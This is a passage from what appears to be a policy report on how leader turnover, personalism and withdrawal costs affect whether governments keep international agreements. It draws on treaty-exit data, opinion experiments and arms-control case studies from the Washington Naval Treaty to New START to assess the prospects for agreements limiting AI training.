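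Further evidence, on trade, seems at first to conflict with this. McGillivray and Smith, whose theory is that partners punish leaders instead of countries, found that trade between two states tends to fall when an autocracy changes leader but barely changes when a democracy does. Rosendorff and Smith (2015) found that a change of leader in an autocracy greatly increased the risk of a dispute at the World Trade Organization, whereas a change in a democracy did not increase it and may have reduced it.

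These results are consistent if new democratic governments change their trade policy mostly within the rules. A government can negotiate a new deal or lower a tariff without giving anyone grounds to complain. A new American administration that wants different terms in an AI agreement may be manageable if it uses the agreement's own procedures to get them.

*Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (IGCC, 2023), published before Trump's return to office, applied the argument for democratic consistency to the United States. In it, Mattes discussed the findings against the background of the Obama, Trump and Biden presidencies. The findings are an average across a century of democracies, so they are compatible with one president dropping several agreements in a single term, as Trump had already done.

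A new coalition can also make an agreement possible. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* uses the same CHISOLS data and finds that a long-running rivalry is much more likely to end after one of the rivals changes coalition. A succession that puts an existing AI agreement at risk could therefore also allow a new one that the old ruler would have rejected.

A new ruler's preferences may matter especially in an autocracy. Scholars often argue that hawks make better peacemakers, because voters trust a hawk who says a deal is safe, as Americans trusted Richard Nixon when he went to China. Goldfien argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that this advantage matters little to a ruler who doesn't answer to voters. A dove who rules an autocracy can act on his desire for a deal, so doves should make better peacemakers there. By the same reasoning, a personalist leader who fears AI could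 agree to limits on it quickly.

### When a personalist ruler falls ill

Comparing the years after a leader's exit with other years can mislead, because leaders often fall in an economic crisis or a revolt that might have made the government break its promises whoever was in charge. *Personalist Property* (2023), a workshop paper on autocracies that seize foreign companies' assets, avoids this problem by looking at exits through illness and accident, whose timing doesn't depend on the economy. The paper covers 86 such exits between 1950 and 2010 and scores each ruler on the eight-question index of personalism.

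While the ruler was in office, personalism had little effect on the risk of seizure. Raising his personalism score by one standard deviation, a typical gap between rulers, changed the yearly chance of a seizure by less than two percentage points in either direction. The paper suggests that opposing effects cancel out. Fewer people can stop a personalist from taking a company's assets, but he loses more by scaring investors away, because he expects to rule for longer and can often take a cut of the profits. This is about as direct a test as exists of the idea that entrenched rulers keep their word because they expect to stay in power, and it suggests that the incentive is real but not decisive.

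Things changed after he left. The main statistical model estimates the chance of a seizure as

βT + γP + δ(T × P) + other factors

where T is 1 in the transition period after a leader's exit and 0 otherwise, and P is the departing ruler's personalism in standard deviations from the average. β is the effect of an exit when the old ruler was average, γ is the effect of P in ordinary years, and δ is the extra effect of an exit for each step up in P. In the version that compares each country with itself over time, β is 0.034, too small to distinguish from zero, and δ is 0.154. After a ruler one standard deviation more personalist than average, the chance of a seizure therefore rises by about 19 percentage points. The average in the data is only 6 percent a year.

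Azerbaijan shows how this can happen. President Heydar Aliyev died in 2003 and his son Ilham succeeded him. In 2005, Ilham jailed his economy minister, Farhad Aliyev (no relation), and the minister's brother, who was a partner in an aluminium business with a foreign company, Fondel. Fondel says the government began interfering with its operations that month, and the company lost its stake. Fondel had relied on a patron who lost his place in the coalition supporting the president.

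Another of the paper's explanations is that a new ruler cannot expect supporters to trust his promises of future rewards, so he rewards them at once with whatever he can seize. Laurent Kabila, who took over the Congo from the ailing Mobutu Sese Seko in 1997, extorted money from investors and sold a monopoly on diamond exports for $20 million to fund a war. A ruler in that position could also reward a general or a loyal technology company by exempting them from limits on AI training, even if he had no objection to the AI agreement itself.

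The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The same equation implies that an exit lowers the chance of a seizure by 12 points when the old ruler was one standard deviation less personalist than average, which is impossible if the baseline chance was only 6 percent. The transition period covers 170 country-years, so a 6 percent rate means that about ten of them had any seizure. With a different index of personalism, the interaction (δ) is no longer statistically significant, although a simpler split between more and less personalist rulers still gives an increase of 8 to 10 points. Filling in missing data lowers the main estimate to about 7 points.

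Other evidence supports the general idea that personalist successions are less stable. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, whose figures the paper cites, found that single-party regimes survived a leader's death in office 96 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for personalist regimes. But even a surviving regime can change its policy. Four weeks after Mao died in 1976, his successors jailed the radicals known as the Gang of Four, and power gradually moved to people who transformed the economy. Datasets of regime change don't record this shift because the Communist Party stayed in charge.

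For AI safety agreements, this makes the health of Xi and Putin a more pressing concern than their day-to-day changes of mood. A partner that has watched a personalist leader comply for ten years has learned about that leader's interests, but very little about what the next leader will do.

### Treaties that autocrats have reason to keep

Autocrats cooperate readily in at least one field, investment protection. Bilateral investment treaties commit two governments to protect each other's investors, and let a mistreated investor take the host government to an international tribunal. Belarus's Alexander Lukashenko signed 50 of them, while Israel's Benjamin Netanyahu signed 6. Up to 2010, the average autocracy had faced less than one claim under such treaties, compared with almost three for the average democracy.

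In *Cooperative Autocracies*, Arias, Hollyer and Rosendorff explain this by arguing that the treaties help dictators stay in power. Investors already expect most democracies to respect property, so a treaty adds little. They distrust dictators, so a treaty that constrains a dictator can attract money he would not otherwise get. He can share that money with his supporters, for example by requiring foreign companies to take on local partners, which gives the supporters more reason to keep him in power.

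Arias and colleagues tested this on 921 leaders in 132 countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, between 1960 and 2013. They estimated how signing treaties affected the chance that a leader still in office would lose it at a given moment. In the most autocratic countries, a leader's first treaty cut that chance by 87 percent. In countries scoring 5 or more on a democracy scale from −10 to 10, they found no clear effect.

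An 87 percent cut is hard to believe. The coefficients in the article's main table imply a cut of roughly 30 to 45 percent, depending on the model. Secure rulers may also have more time to negotiate treaties and more partners willing to sign them. Arias and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching similar leaders and by other methods, and the result held. They also found that credit ratings improved after autocracies signed, though the Standard & Poor's ratings they used covered only 16 autocracies.

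The low number of claims against dictators is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it looks. Many claims against democracies are frivolous, and investors may hesitate to sue a dictator who still controls their factories.

The study is also limited because it measures autocracy, not personalism, so its cooperative autocrats include both party chairmen and rulers who answer to nobody. The difference can matter a great deal. Blattman and colleagues found that whenever autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, personalist regimes accounted for most of the shortfall. This held across eight sets of GDP figures and six measures of personalism.

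Still, the investment treaties are the best evidence that agreements with autocrats can be worth having. They reward the ruler while he complies, and an outside tribunal can make him pay compensation if he doesn't. An AI agreement could likewise give a government chips, investment or access to foreign models for as long as it complied. A limit on training alone offers no such reward, and no tribunal could make the United States or China give up a lead in AI that it gained by cheating.

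### From alliances and aluminium to AI

These studies count only visible breaches. Alliances end publicly, trade disputes need a complainant, and companies notice when a government seizes their property. Data collected this way would miss a secret training run or a hotline that nobody answers. If personalist leaders prefer cheating in secret to withdrawing openly, the figures understate the risk.

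Few of the rulers in the samples ran great powers. Weeks checked her results by leaving out the Soviet Union, China and the United States, separately and in combinations, and the pattern survived. This makes the finding more robust, but it also means that smaller states are enough to produce the pattern. Many of those states could expect a stronger partner to punish a broken promise. The United States and China can hurt each other, but nobody else can easily punish either of them. Neither needs an investment treaty to attract capital the way a poor dictatorship does.

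Most of the data are also old. Weeks's data on disputes end in 1999, the data on bilateral alliances in 2001, those on seizures in 2010 and those on investment treaties in 2013. Leeds and Mattes's data run to 2018, so they cover less than two years of Trump's first term and the year China abolished presidential term limits. The contrast between democracies and autocracies may have weakened since then. Stockholm University's *Research project Democracy, Autocracy, and International Cooperation (DEMCOOP)* starts from the observation that several democracies have become less supportive of international organisations while autocracies have increased their commitments.

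A democracy with a personalist leader is the hardest case to classify. Leeds and Mattes attribute democratic consistency to how democracies choose leaders and make policy. Trump has weakened both restraints by gaining control over his party's nominations and by conducting much of his diplomacy without Congress. But elections still replace one coalition with another, as they did in 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025. If presidents can now change policy as freely as autocrats, US commitments would be as sensitive to a new coalition as an autocracy's, and elections can bring one to power every few years. The United States could then be a less dependable partner than a dictatorship whose ruler stays for decades.

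No study here tests that possibility. The nearest comparison is Weeks's finding that threats by new democracies met almost as much resistance as threats by personalist regimes. Her explanation is that foreigners couldn't yet tell whether the new democracies' written rules would hold. Governments dealing with Washington now have a similar problem. They would learn more from seeing Congress or a court stop a president from dropping an agreement than from his promise to keep it.

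## Treaty data and opinion surveys on the cost of leaving

A president who leaves an agreement through its own exit procedure breaks no international law, so if anything deters him, it is the reaction of other governments, investors and voters. Political scientists have measured some of these reactions, though mostly for agreements far less prominent than a limit on AI training would be.

### How often governments leave

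Counts of treaty exits vary widely because researchers count different things. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer found 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the UN Secretary-General between 1945 and 2004, according to Couveinhes Matsumoto (2022), in *De quoi les dénonciations contemporaines sont-elles le nom ?* Most were administrative, such as when a newer treaty had replaced an old one. Bang-Jensen (2022), in *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, counted more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019. The countries most prone to leaving included Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, even allowing for how many treaties they join, so a high exit rate is poor evidence of hostility to cooperation. Countries with strong women's rights, for example, were more likely to leave old labour conventions that kept women out of certain jobs.

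Couveinhes Matsumoto objects that such totals obscure the political exits of the past decade by counting them with a century of routine ones. He would group a government's withdrawals with its refusals to ratify or renew treaties and its cuts to international funding when they all serve the same policy. That approach suits AI agreements because a hostile government could let them lapse instead of formally withdrawing.

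International organisations lose members less often. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, three to four a year worldwide, with no upward trend. Before 2026 the United States had left 18 organisations, never more than two in a year. In January 2026 Trump announced that it would leave 66 international bodies at once. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out in Good Authority that only six of these are formal organisations with a founding treaty, a secretariat and at least three member states. Leaving those six would still be three times the previous American record for one year. Some of the other bodies, such as the UN University, have no member states.

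Their definition also excludes the Paris climate agreement and arms treaties such as New START, and would exclude an AI hotline between Washington and Beijing. The low exit rate is therefore weak evidence of how long a free-standing AI agreement would last. Bang-Jensen found that states leave security treaties less often than economic, labour or environmental ones, which is slightly more encouraging.

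### Populists and threats to leave

Countries are more likely to leave an organisation when their preferences have moved away from those of other members, or when they are losing power relative to them, because a declining country does better to act while it still has leverage. Populism and nationalism do not consistently drive withdrawal in von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's data, although some scholars give nationalism a larger role. Populist leaders complain more about international organisations but don't leave them at a higher rate.

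Populism differs from personalism, since a populist may face a strong party and a personalist may have no interest in appealing to the public, so these results are only indirect evidence about personalist leaders. They do suggest that a leader's speeches poorly predict his actions. *Beyond Exit* (2024) compares Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary with the first Trump administration and finds that both often criticised, obstructed and extorted international institutions but rarely left them. *Private Participation* (Carnegie, Clark and Kaya, 2024) uses International Monetary Fund records and finds that populists prefer to deal with the Fund in private, where they can get its benefits without the political damage of being seen to cooperate. A president might likewise denounce an AI agreement at rallies while his officials kept answering the hotline.

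Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that governments carry out only about 10 percent of their threats to leave, and that two thirds of actual withdrawals were attempts to negotiate change. In 2018 Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for international mail, won lower costs for the United States, and cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect. The same year he threatened to leave NATO, and other members sped up their increases in defence spending.

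The 90 percent figure includes both leaders who dropped a threat because they got what they wanted and leaders who were bluffing, so it doesn't measure how often threats end in renegotiation. An exit alone rarely leads to deep reform. But a threat does a transactional leader little harm and sometimes wins concessions, so partners in an AI agreement should expect many. They should treat most of them as opening bids and keep in mind that each concession makes the next threat more attractive.

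About half of the countries that withdraw from an organisation later return, so leaving is also often temporary. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, under Reagan, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. It is due to leave for the third time on 31 December 2026. Its five-year absence from 2018 did limited harm, but an absence that long from an agreement limiting AI training could make the limit pointless.

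### How the remaining members react

The best estimate of what a state loses by leaving a treaty comes from *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023), which uses the UN's public register of treaties. The data cover 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, with 74,255 ratifications and only 1,430 withdrawals. In 572 of the withdrawals, one state left while others remained bound. Because one exit can prompt more, Schmidt focused on the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave.

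He wanted to know whether the treaty's other members then became less willing to join treaties with the country that had left. A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because ratifications might have been falling everywhere. He therefore compared members of the abandoned treaty with similar countries outside it. For each country, he counted how many treaties it ratified per year that the departing country had already joined. The effect of an exit is

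(members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

In Schmidt's illustration, the average number of such ratifications falls from 1.5 to 0.5 for members and from 1 to 0.5 for non-members. Half of the members' decline would probably have happened anyway, so the effect is −0.5. For the real analysis, he converted the counts to logarithms so the result can be read roughly as a percentage. He also matched members with non-members that had traded and signed treaties with the departing country at similar rates over the previous four years.

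After a country left a treaty, the remaining members joined 7.9 percent fewer treaties with it over seven years, relative to non-members. The abstract of Schmidt's published article gives the same figure. The gap was 5.3 percent one year after the exit and 9.8 percent after four. The roughly 25 members of a typical treaty would together have made 368 such ratifications over the seven years if the country had stayed, and its exit reduces that number by 29.

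Two findings count against the alternative explanation that relations had already soured and the exit was only a symptom. If that were so, the decline should have begun before the exit, but Schmidt found no earlier decline when he reran the analysis as if each exit had happened two years sooner. The departing countries also did not start avoiding their former partners in particular.

Non-members barely changed their behaviour. This counts against the idea that leaving gives a country a general reputation for unreliability, because withdrawals are public and every country can draw the same lesson. Schmidt attributes the difference to members' direct experience of the break. They kept their commitments, often have to defend the treaty in public, and are harmed when it weakens. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, Iran's president said the exit had destroyed mutual trust.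 Australia was not a party, and its prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, expressed regret while noting that Trump had long promised to leave.

The reaction was stronger when a major power left and when the treaty had many members. Leaving an economic or security treaty also damaged cooperation on human rights and the environment, while leaving a human rights or environmental treaty did less damage to economic and security cooperation. If other governments saw an AI agreement as protecting their security, a great power that left it might therefore lose cooperation on unrelated issues.

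But several features of the data make it risky to apply the 7.9 percent to AI:

- Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties.
- Treaties with fewer than 19 members showed no statistically significant effect, and the first serious limits on AI might involve only a handful of states.
- Schmidt left out bilateral treaties, because the register usually doesn't show which side ended them.
- The register also misses governments that stop complying without ever announcing that they have left.

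Schmidt's explanation implies that the cost of leaving an agreement depends on which countries belong to it. If the United States left a two-party AI agreement with China, China would be angry, but other governments would have little reason to treat Washington differently.

Some outsiders do seem to react to withdrawal, however. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) associates leaving an organisation with worse political-risk ratings and lower investor confidence. Countries that leave are also less likely to win election to the UN Security Council, though this does not deter the United States, China or Russia, which have permanent seats. Measurable economic losses were limited, partly because governments choose to leave organisations they can do without.

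A powerful country's exit can also encourage others to leave. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries followed over the next five years. Yet organisations usually survive. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that losing founding members can hasten an organisation's end, but that losing economically powerful members seems to help it survive, often because the organisation reforms or those members return. An agreement between two governments, however, has no other members to keep it going if one leaves.

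### Leaving Paris twice

The Paris climate agreement is the clearest recent case of successive presidents reversing each other. Barack Obama joined it in 2016 as an executive agreement, so his successors could leave and rejoin on their own authority. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. Schmidt recounts that the chair of the group of least developed countries called the decision a "betrayal". The agreement's notice rules delayed the exit until 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Joe Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a member again on 19 February 2021, after 107 days outside. On 20 January 2025 Trump ordered a second withdrawal, which took effect a year later.

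In Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026), Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate describe an experiment in the United States in early January 2025, when a second exit under Trump was likely but not yet certain. Respondents read that experts expected the country to leave, that experts expected it to stay, or that the outcome was uncertain. Those who read that it would probably leave expressed less support for the agreement, especially Republicans.

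The researchers questioned some of the same people again between 23 January and 27 February, after the announcement. Republican support for the agreement had fallen by 9.3 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because everyone could have heard the news by then and there was no comparison group. Other events of Trump's first weeks in office may have contributed to the drop. The article also gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is unclear how precise the estimate is.

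In Argentina, the researchers randomly told some respondents that their own country might leave the Paris Agreement and others that the United States had left, while a third group read only background on the agreement. The prospect of an Argentine exit lowered support for the agreement and for international law in general. It also slightly reduced concern about climate change, which didn't happen in the United States. News of the American exit caused a small decline in climate attitudes but had no meaningful effect on support for the agreement. Foreign publics, like the foreign governments in Schmidt's data, seem to react most to their own countries' commitments.

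These results weaken the case that voters will punish a leader for dropping an AI agreement. The supporters he most needs may decide that it wasn't worth keeping once he rejects it. Arias and Bassan-Nygate suggest that views on climate moved in Argentina because they are less polarised there than in the United States. If opinions on AI are similarly unsettled, a leader who left an AI agreement might change voters' minds about the dangers of AI as well as about the agreement.

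### Who pays for an exit

If a president withdrew from a typical treaty in Schmidt's data with two years remaining in office, and the 29 lost ratifications were spread evenly over seven years, about eight would fall in his own term and 21 in his successors'. His real share would probably be smaller, because the effect takes a few years to peak. Xi could bear more of the losses himself, but at 73 he would have to rule until he was 80 to bear all of them.

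Even the consequences that fall on the president himself may not bother him, because they consist of other countries not joining treaties, and a leader who dislikes treaties may not regard that as a loss. Schmidt compared countries that had left a treaty with similar countries that hadn't, and found no link between leaving and a change of leader over the following years. The threat of removal in McGillivray and Smith's models therefore seems empty for the average treaty, though few citizens would have heard of such a treaty. The threat might be real if breaking an AI agreement led to visible foreign retaliation.

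McGillivray and Smith also expect partners to forgive a country once the offending leader has gone. Schmidt tested this by comparing exits followed by a change of leader within six years with exits that were not. Ratifications fell by about the same amount in both groups, which suggests that partners continue to blame the state after the leader has gone.

France is an exception. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle withdrew from the NATO agreement governing allied forces on each other's territory and ordered American troops to leave. For the next few years, NATO members joined fewer treaties with France, relative to other countries. But their ratifications began to recover around the time of de Gaulle's death in 1970 and were back to their earlier level by 1972. Many allies had attributed the exit to de Gaulle's personality and believed they could wait him out.

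Personalist leaders may be closer to de Gaulle than to the average leader in the data, because foreigners can easily attribute a decision to the one man who made it. Schmidt's test also doesn't distinguish changes of leader that bring in a new supporting coalition from those that don't. If partners forgive only when a new coalition takes over, averaging the two kinds of succession would hide that pattern.

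A leader with a short horizon has little reason to fear being blamed for leaving an agreement, whether partners blame him or his country. If they blame him personally, his country recovers when he leaves office, so he need not worry about doing it lasting harm. If they blame the country, his successors bear the harm, which would deter only a leader who cares about what happens after his term.

After Biden rejoined the Paris agreement, other governments could still treat the first exit as Trump's personal decision. That became harder after American voters returned him to office and he left again. Partners now have reason to expect that a commitment resting on one president's signature will last only until the White House changes parties. A future president who opposed all of Trump's exits might still have to offer more than a signature to get an AI agreement that others would rely on.

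## How nuclear and naval arms treaties ended or survived

Legislatures ratified most arms control treaties, and some treaties let inspectors count missiles on the other side's bases. Several collapsed despite these protections, sometimes under leaders who were neither personalist nor transactional.

A fair way to judge a leader's responsibility for the end of a treaty is to ask whether another leader with the same supporting coalition and foreign rivals would probably have done the same thing. Nobody can be certain of the answer, and six cases can't establish a general rule.

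| Agreement | Legal form | Who broke or left it | How it failed | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922–1936 | Treaty | Japan, under a weak civilian government | Withdrawal | Interests, as the navy saw them |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972–2002 | Treaty | George W. Bush | Withdrawal | Interests and a new coalition |
| North Korea in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1985–2003 | Treaty | Kim Il Sung, Kim Jong Il | Violation, forced renegotiation, withdrawal | The ruling family's interests |
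| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1988–2019 | Treaty | Putin, then Trump | Violation, then withdrawal | Mostly interests |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015–2025 | Political commitment | Trump, then Iran | Withdrawal, then open breaches | Leadership and a new coalition |
| New START, 2011–2026 | Treaty | Putin, then nobody renewed it | Violation, then lapse | Both |

### Two exits without a personalist leader

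On 6 February 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. The treaty capped total battleship tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, and it provided for no inspections.

Under Article XXIII, the Washington Naval Treaty would stay in force until at least the end of 1936. Any of its five parties could end it for all of them, then or later, by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936.

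Japan had no dictator, and at least ten prime ministers had held office since the signing. The prime minister in 1934, Okada Keisuke, was a retired admiral who had supported naval limits. But the navy's commanders believed that a fleet 60 percent the size of the American one would lose a war in the western Pacific. Officers who opposed the limits had driven their rivals out of senior posts, and politicians who defied them risked their lives. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi after he pushed through further limits in 1930, and naval officers murdered Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi in 1932.

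Okada was a heavily constrained leader, but the people constraining him wanted to leave the naval treaties. His case weakens the idea that checks on a leader protect agreements. A head of government who wanted to keep an AI agreement might likewise be unable to if his armed forces wanted to race and he was too weak to overrule them.

Japan also used the notice period to begin designing the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, while the treaty still capped new battleships at 35,000.

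The United States, a stable democracy, ended the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it on 26 May 1972, and the US Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. It restricted defences against long-range missiles so that neither side could hope to strike first and then shoot down the retaliation. Each side checked the other by satellite, without visiting its bases. In 1983 American satellites detected a banned radar near Krasnoyarsk, and in 1989, under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty survived this breach, which lasted through several changes of Soviet leader.

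The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, but Article XV let either party leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised that party's supreme interests. George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and Bush wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. Congress had already voted by large majorities in 1999 to deploy a national missile defence once the technology was ready, and Bill Clinton had signed the bill. But Clinton had tried to amend the treaty rather than leave it, so the change of governing coalition also mattered. Bush's party had the power to restrain him, but it agreed with him.

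Moscow had warned that an American exit from the ABM Treaty would justify leaving START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons. But Russia, by then under Putin, stayed in START and negotiated another treaty (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). Putin complained for years afterwards, and in February 2026 the Russian Foreign Ministry was still citing American missile defence as a reason Russia had stopped fully implementing a later treaty (*Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia*, 2026).

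### Secret weapons in North Korea and Russia

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on 12 December 1985 under Kim Il Sung, promising not to build nuclear weapons. It delayed inspections until 1992. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with the treaty, then found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match the samples, and asked to visit two more sites. On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave the three months' notice of withdrawal that Article X requires. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, after the United States agreed to talks.

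Kim Il Sung died in July 1994, during North Korea's negotiations with the United States. His son Kim Jong Il continued them, and on 21 October the two governments concluded the Agreed Framework, a political commitment. North Korea froze its plutonium facilities in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The succession did little damage to the talks, and Kim Jong Il relied on much the same people as his father. This fits the finding by Leeds and colleagues that alliances are at greater risk when a new coalition takes over.

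The reactors ran years behind schedule, and North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. After the Bush administration confronted it in October 2002, the fuel shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced on 10 January 2003 that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served 89 days of notice in 1993. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the UN doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The UN's position has had little practical effect. North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, and inspectors returned to its main nuclear site only between 2007 and 2009.

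Leadership and state interests are almost impossible to separate in North Korea's case, because the state's main interest was the survival of its ruling family. The Kims wanted a weapon that would deter a foreign attack. The freeze delayed their plutonium programme but did not make them want the weapon less.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them. The treaty had no end date, but its inspections stopped as scheduled in May 2001.

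According to US intelligence, Russia began testing a banned missile, the 9M729, in 2008. It first flew the missile long distances from a fixed launcher, which the INF Treaty allowed for weapons meant for ships. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. A developer could similarly split up a banned AI training run so that each part stayed under the limit.

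In July 2014, the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty but stayed in it. Trump gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Russia consistently denied violating it.

In 2007 Putin complained publicly that several of Russia's neighbours could build missiles that the INF Treaty barred Russia from having. Washington had a similar concern about China, which was not a party to the treaty. Joe Biden's later actions suggest that Trump's character was not decisive in the US withdrawal. Biden rejoined the Paris climate agreement within a month of taking office, but he never tried to revive the INF Treaty, and in 2024 he agreed with Germany to station missiles there that the treaty would have banned. Putin's personal rule may better explain why Russia cheated instead of giving six months' notice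 and leaving. Few officials could have objected, and secrecy let Russia develop the missile while the United States remained bound.

### The Iran nuclear deal

Iran reached its nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union on 14 July 2015. Under the deal, Iran would:

- enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent for 15 years (a bomb typically needs about 90 percent)
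- keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, in the form of a gas compound, for 15 years
- enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges for ten years
- let inspectors monitor its centrifuge production for 20 years and its uranium supply for 25.

In return for Iran's limits on its nuclear program, the other parties would lift sanctions on its oil, banks and trade. The Obama administration estimated that the limits would lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. Breakout time is how long a party needs, once it stops complying, to gain the advantage the agreement denied it, which in this case was enough material for one bomb.

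The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was a political commitment. In November 2015 the State Department told Mike Pompeo, then a congressman, that it was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement and that nobody had signed it. UN Security Council Resolution 2231, adopted on 20 July 2015, gave the deal some legal support by setting out how UN sanctions would end and could return. Any party to the deal could complain of serious violations, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China couldn't protect Iran by blocking the sanctions' return. This "snapback" arrangement was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

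The IAEA confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had made the required cuts, then repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the main limits. Trump left the deal anyway on 8 May 2018. He restored sanctions that also threatened foreign companies trading with Iran, so European governments could stay in the deal but not deliver most of its economic benefits.

Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then broke them step by step. It exceeded the caps on its stockpile and enrichment in July 2019. In February 2021 it ended the inspectors' extra access, and two months later it began enriching to 60 percent. In June 2022 it removed 27 of the agency's cameras, which left a gap in the records of centrifuge production that inspectors could not fill later.

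Biden wanted to restore the Iran nuclear deal, but talks in 2021 and 2022 failed. Iran asked for a guarantee that no future president would leave again, and Biden couldn't give one. By mid-2024 the US government estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in one or two weeks.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its inspection obligations, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency estimated that Iran had held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July, and the remaining inspectors left. Some later returned to undamaged sites, but by the end of the year the agency still couldn't verify what had happened to the uranium.

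France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. The Security Council failed to pass a resolution that would have kept the sanctions lifted, and they returned on 28 September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. The United States had tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but nearly every other Council member said it had lost that right by leaving the 2015 nuclear deal.

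The United States left the Iran nuclear deal after the coalition in the White House changed. Iran's conduct had not changed, so it doesn't explain the exit. In March 2015, before the deal was complete, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Another Republican president might well have left too. But Trump's secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, and national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, had urged him to stay, and he replaced both in the two months before he withdrew. His party made an exit likely, and his control over appointments let him remove people who were slowing it down.

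Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had been in power since 1989 with no fixed term. He distrusted the nuclear deal but kept to its limits for a year after the United States left. Eight years after the American exit, Iran and the United States were in open conflict, and Trump was still insisting to Xi in Shenzhen that "Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon", Ng reports.

### New START, from inspections to expiry

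Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START on 8 April 2010, while Putin was Russia's prime minister. The Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018), and it took effect on 5 February 2011. Article II, in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), gave each side the same limits:

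- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads on them, counting each bomber as one
- 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not.

Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, but inspectors still had to be able to count them. The two governments also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when weapons moved. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) records that they had carried out 328 inspections and sent 25,449 notifications by February 2023.

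New START had a ten-year term under Article XIV, and the parties could extend it by no more than five years. Trump's officials had not decided what to do by May 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019). In 2020 they tried to bring in China, then offered Russia a one-year extension combined with a freeze on all warheads, but the two sides couldn't agree on terms.

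Biden took office 16 days before New START was due to expire. On 3 February 2021, with two days left, he and Putin extended it for the full five years. Tandon (2021), in *U.S. Extends New START Nuclear Treaty With Russia as Rifts Rise*, notes that Washington was also protesting Russia's imprisonment of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, but Biden did not tie the extension to his case. Neither country's interests had changed much in the two weeks since the inauguration, so the change of president best explains the treaty's survival. If the treaty had taken effect a month earlier, it might have expired under Trump.

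Inspections had already stopped in March 2020, when both sides paused them because of the pandemic. The United States tried to restart them in August 2022, six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt. Russia said American travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors out, which the United States denied. Russia then called off a meeting of the commission that handled disputes, and in January 2023 the United States formally accused it of breaking the treaty.

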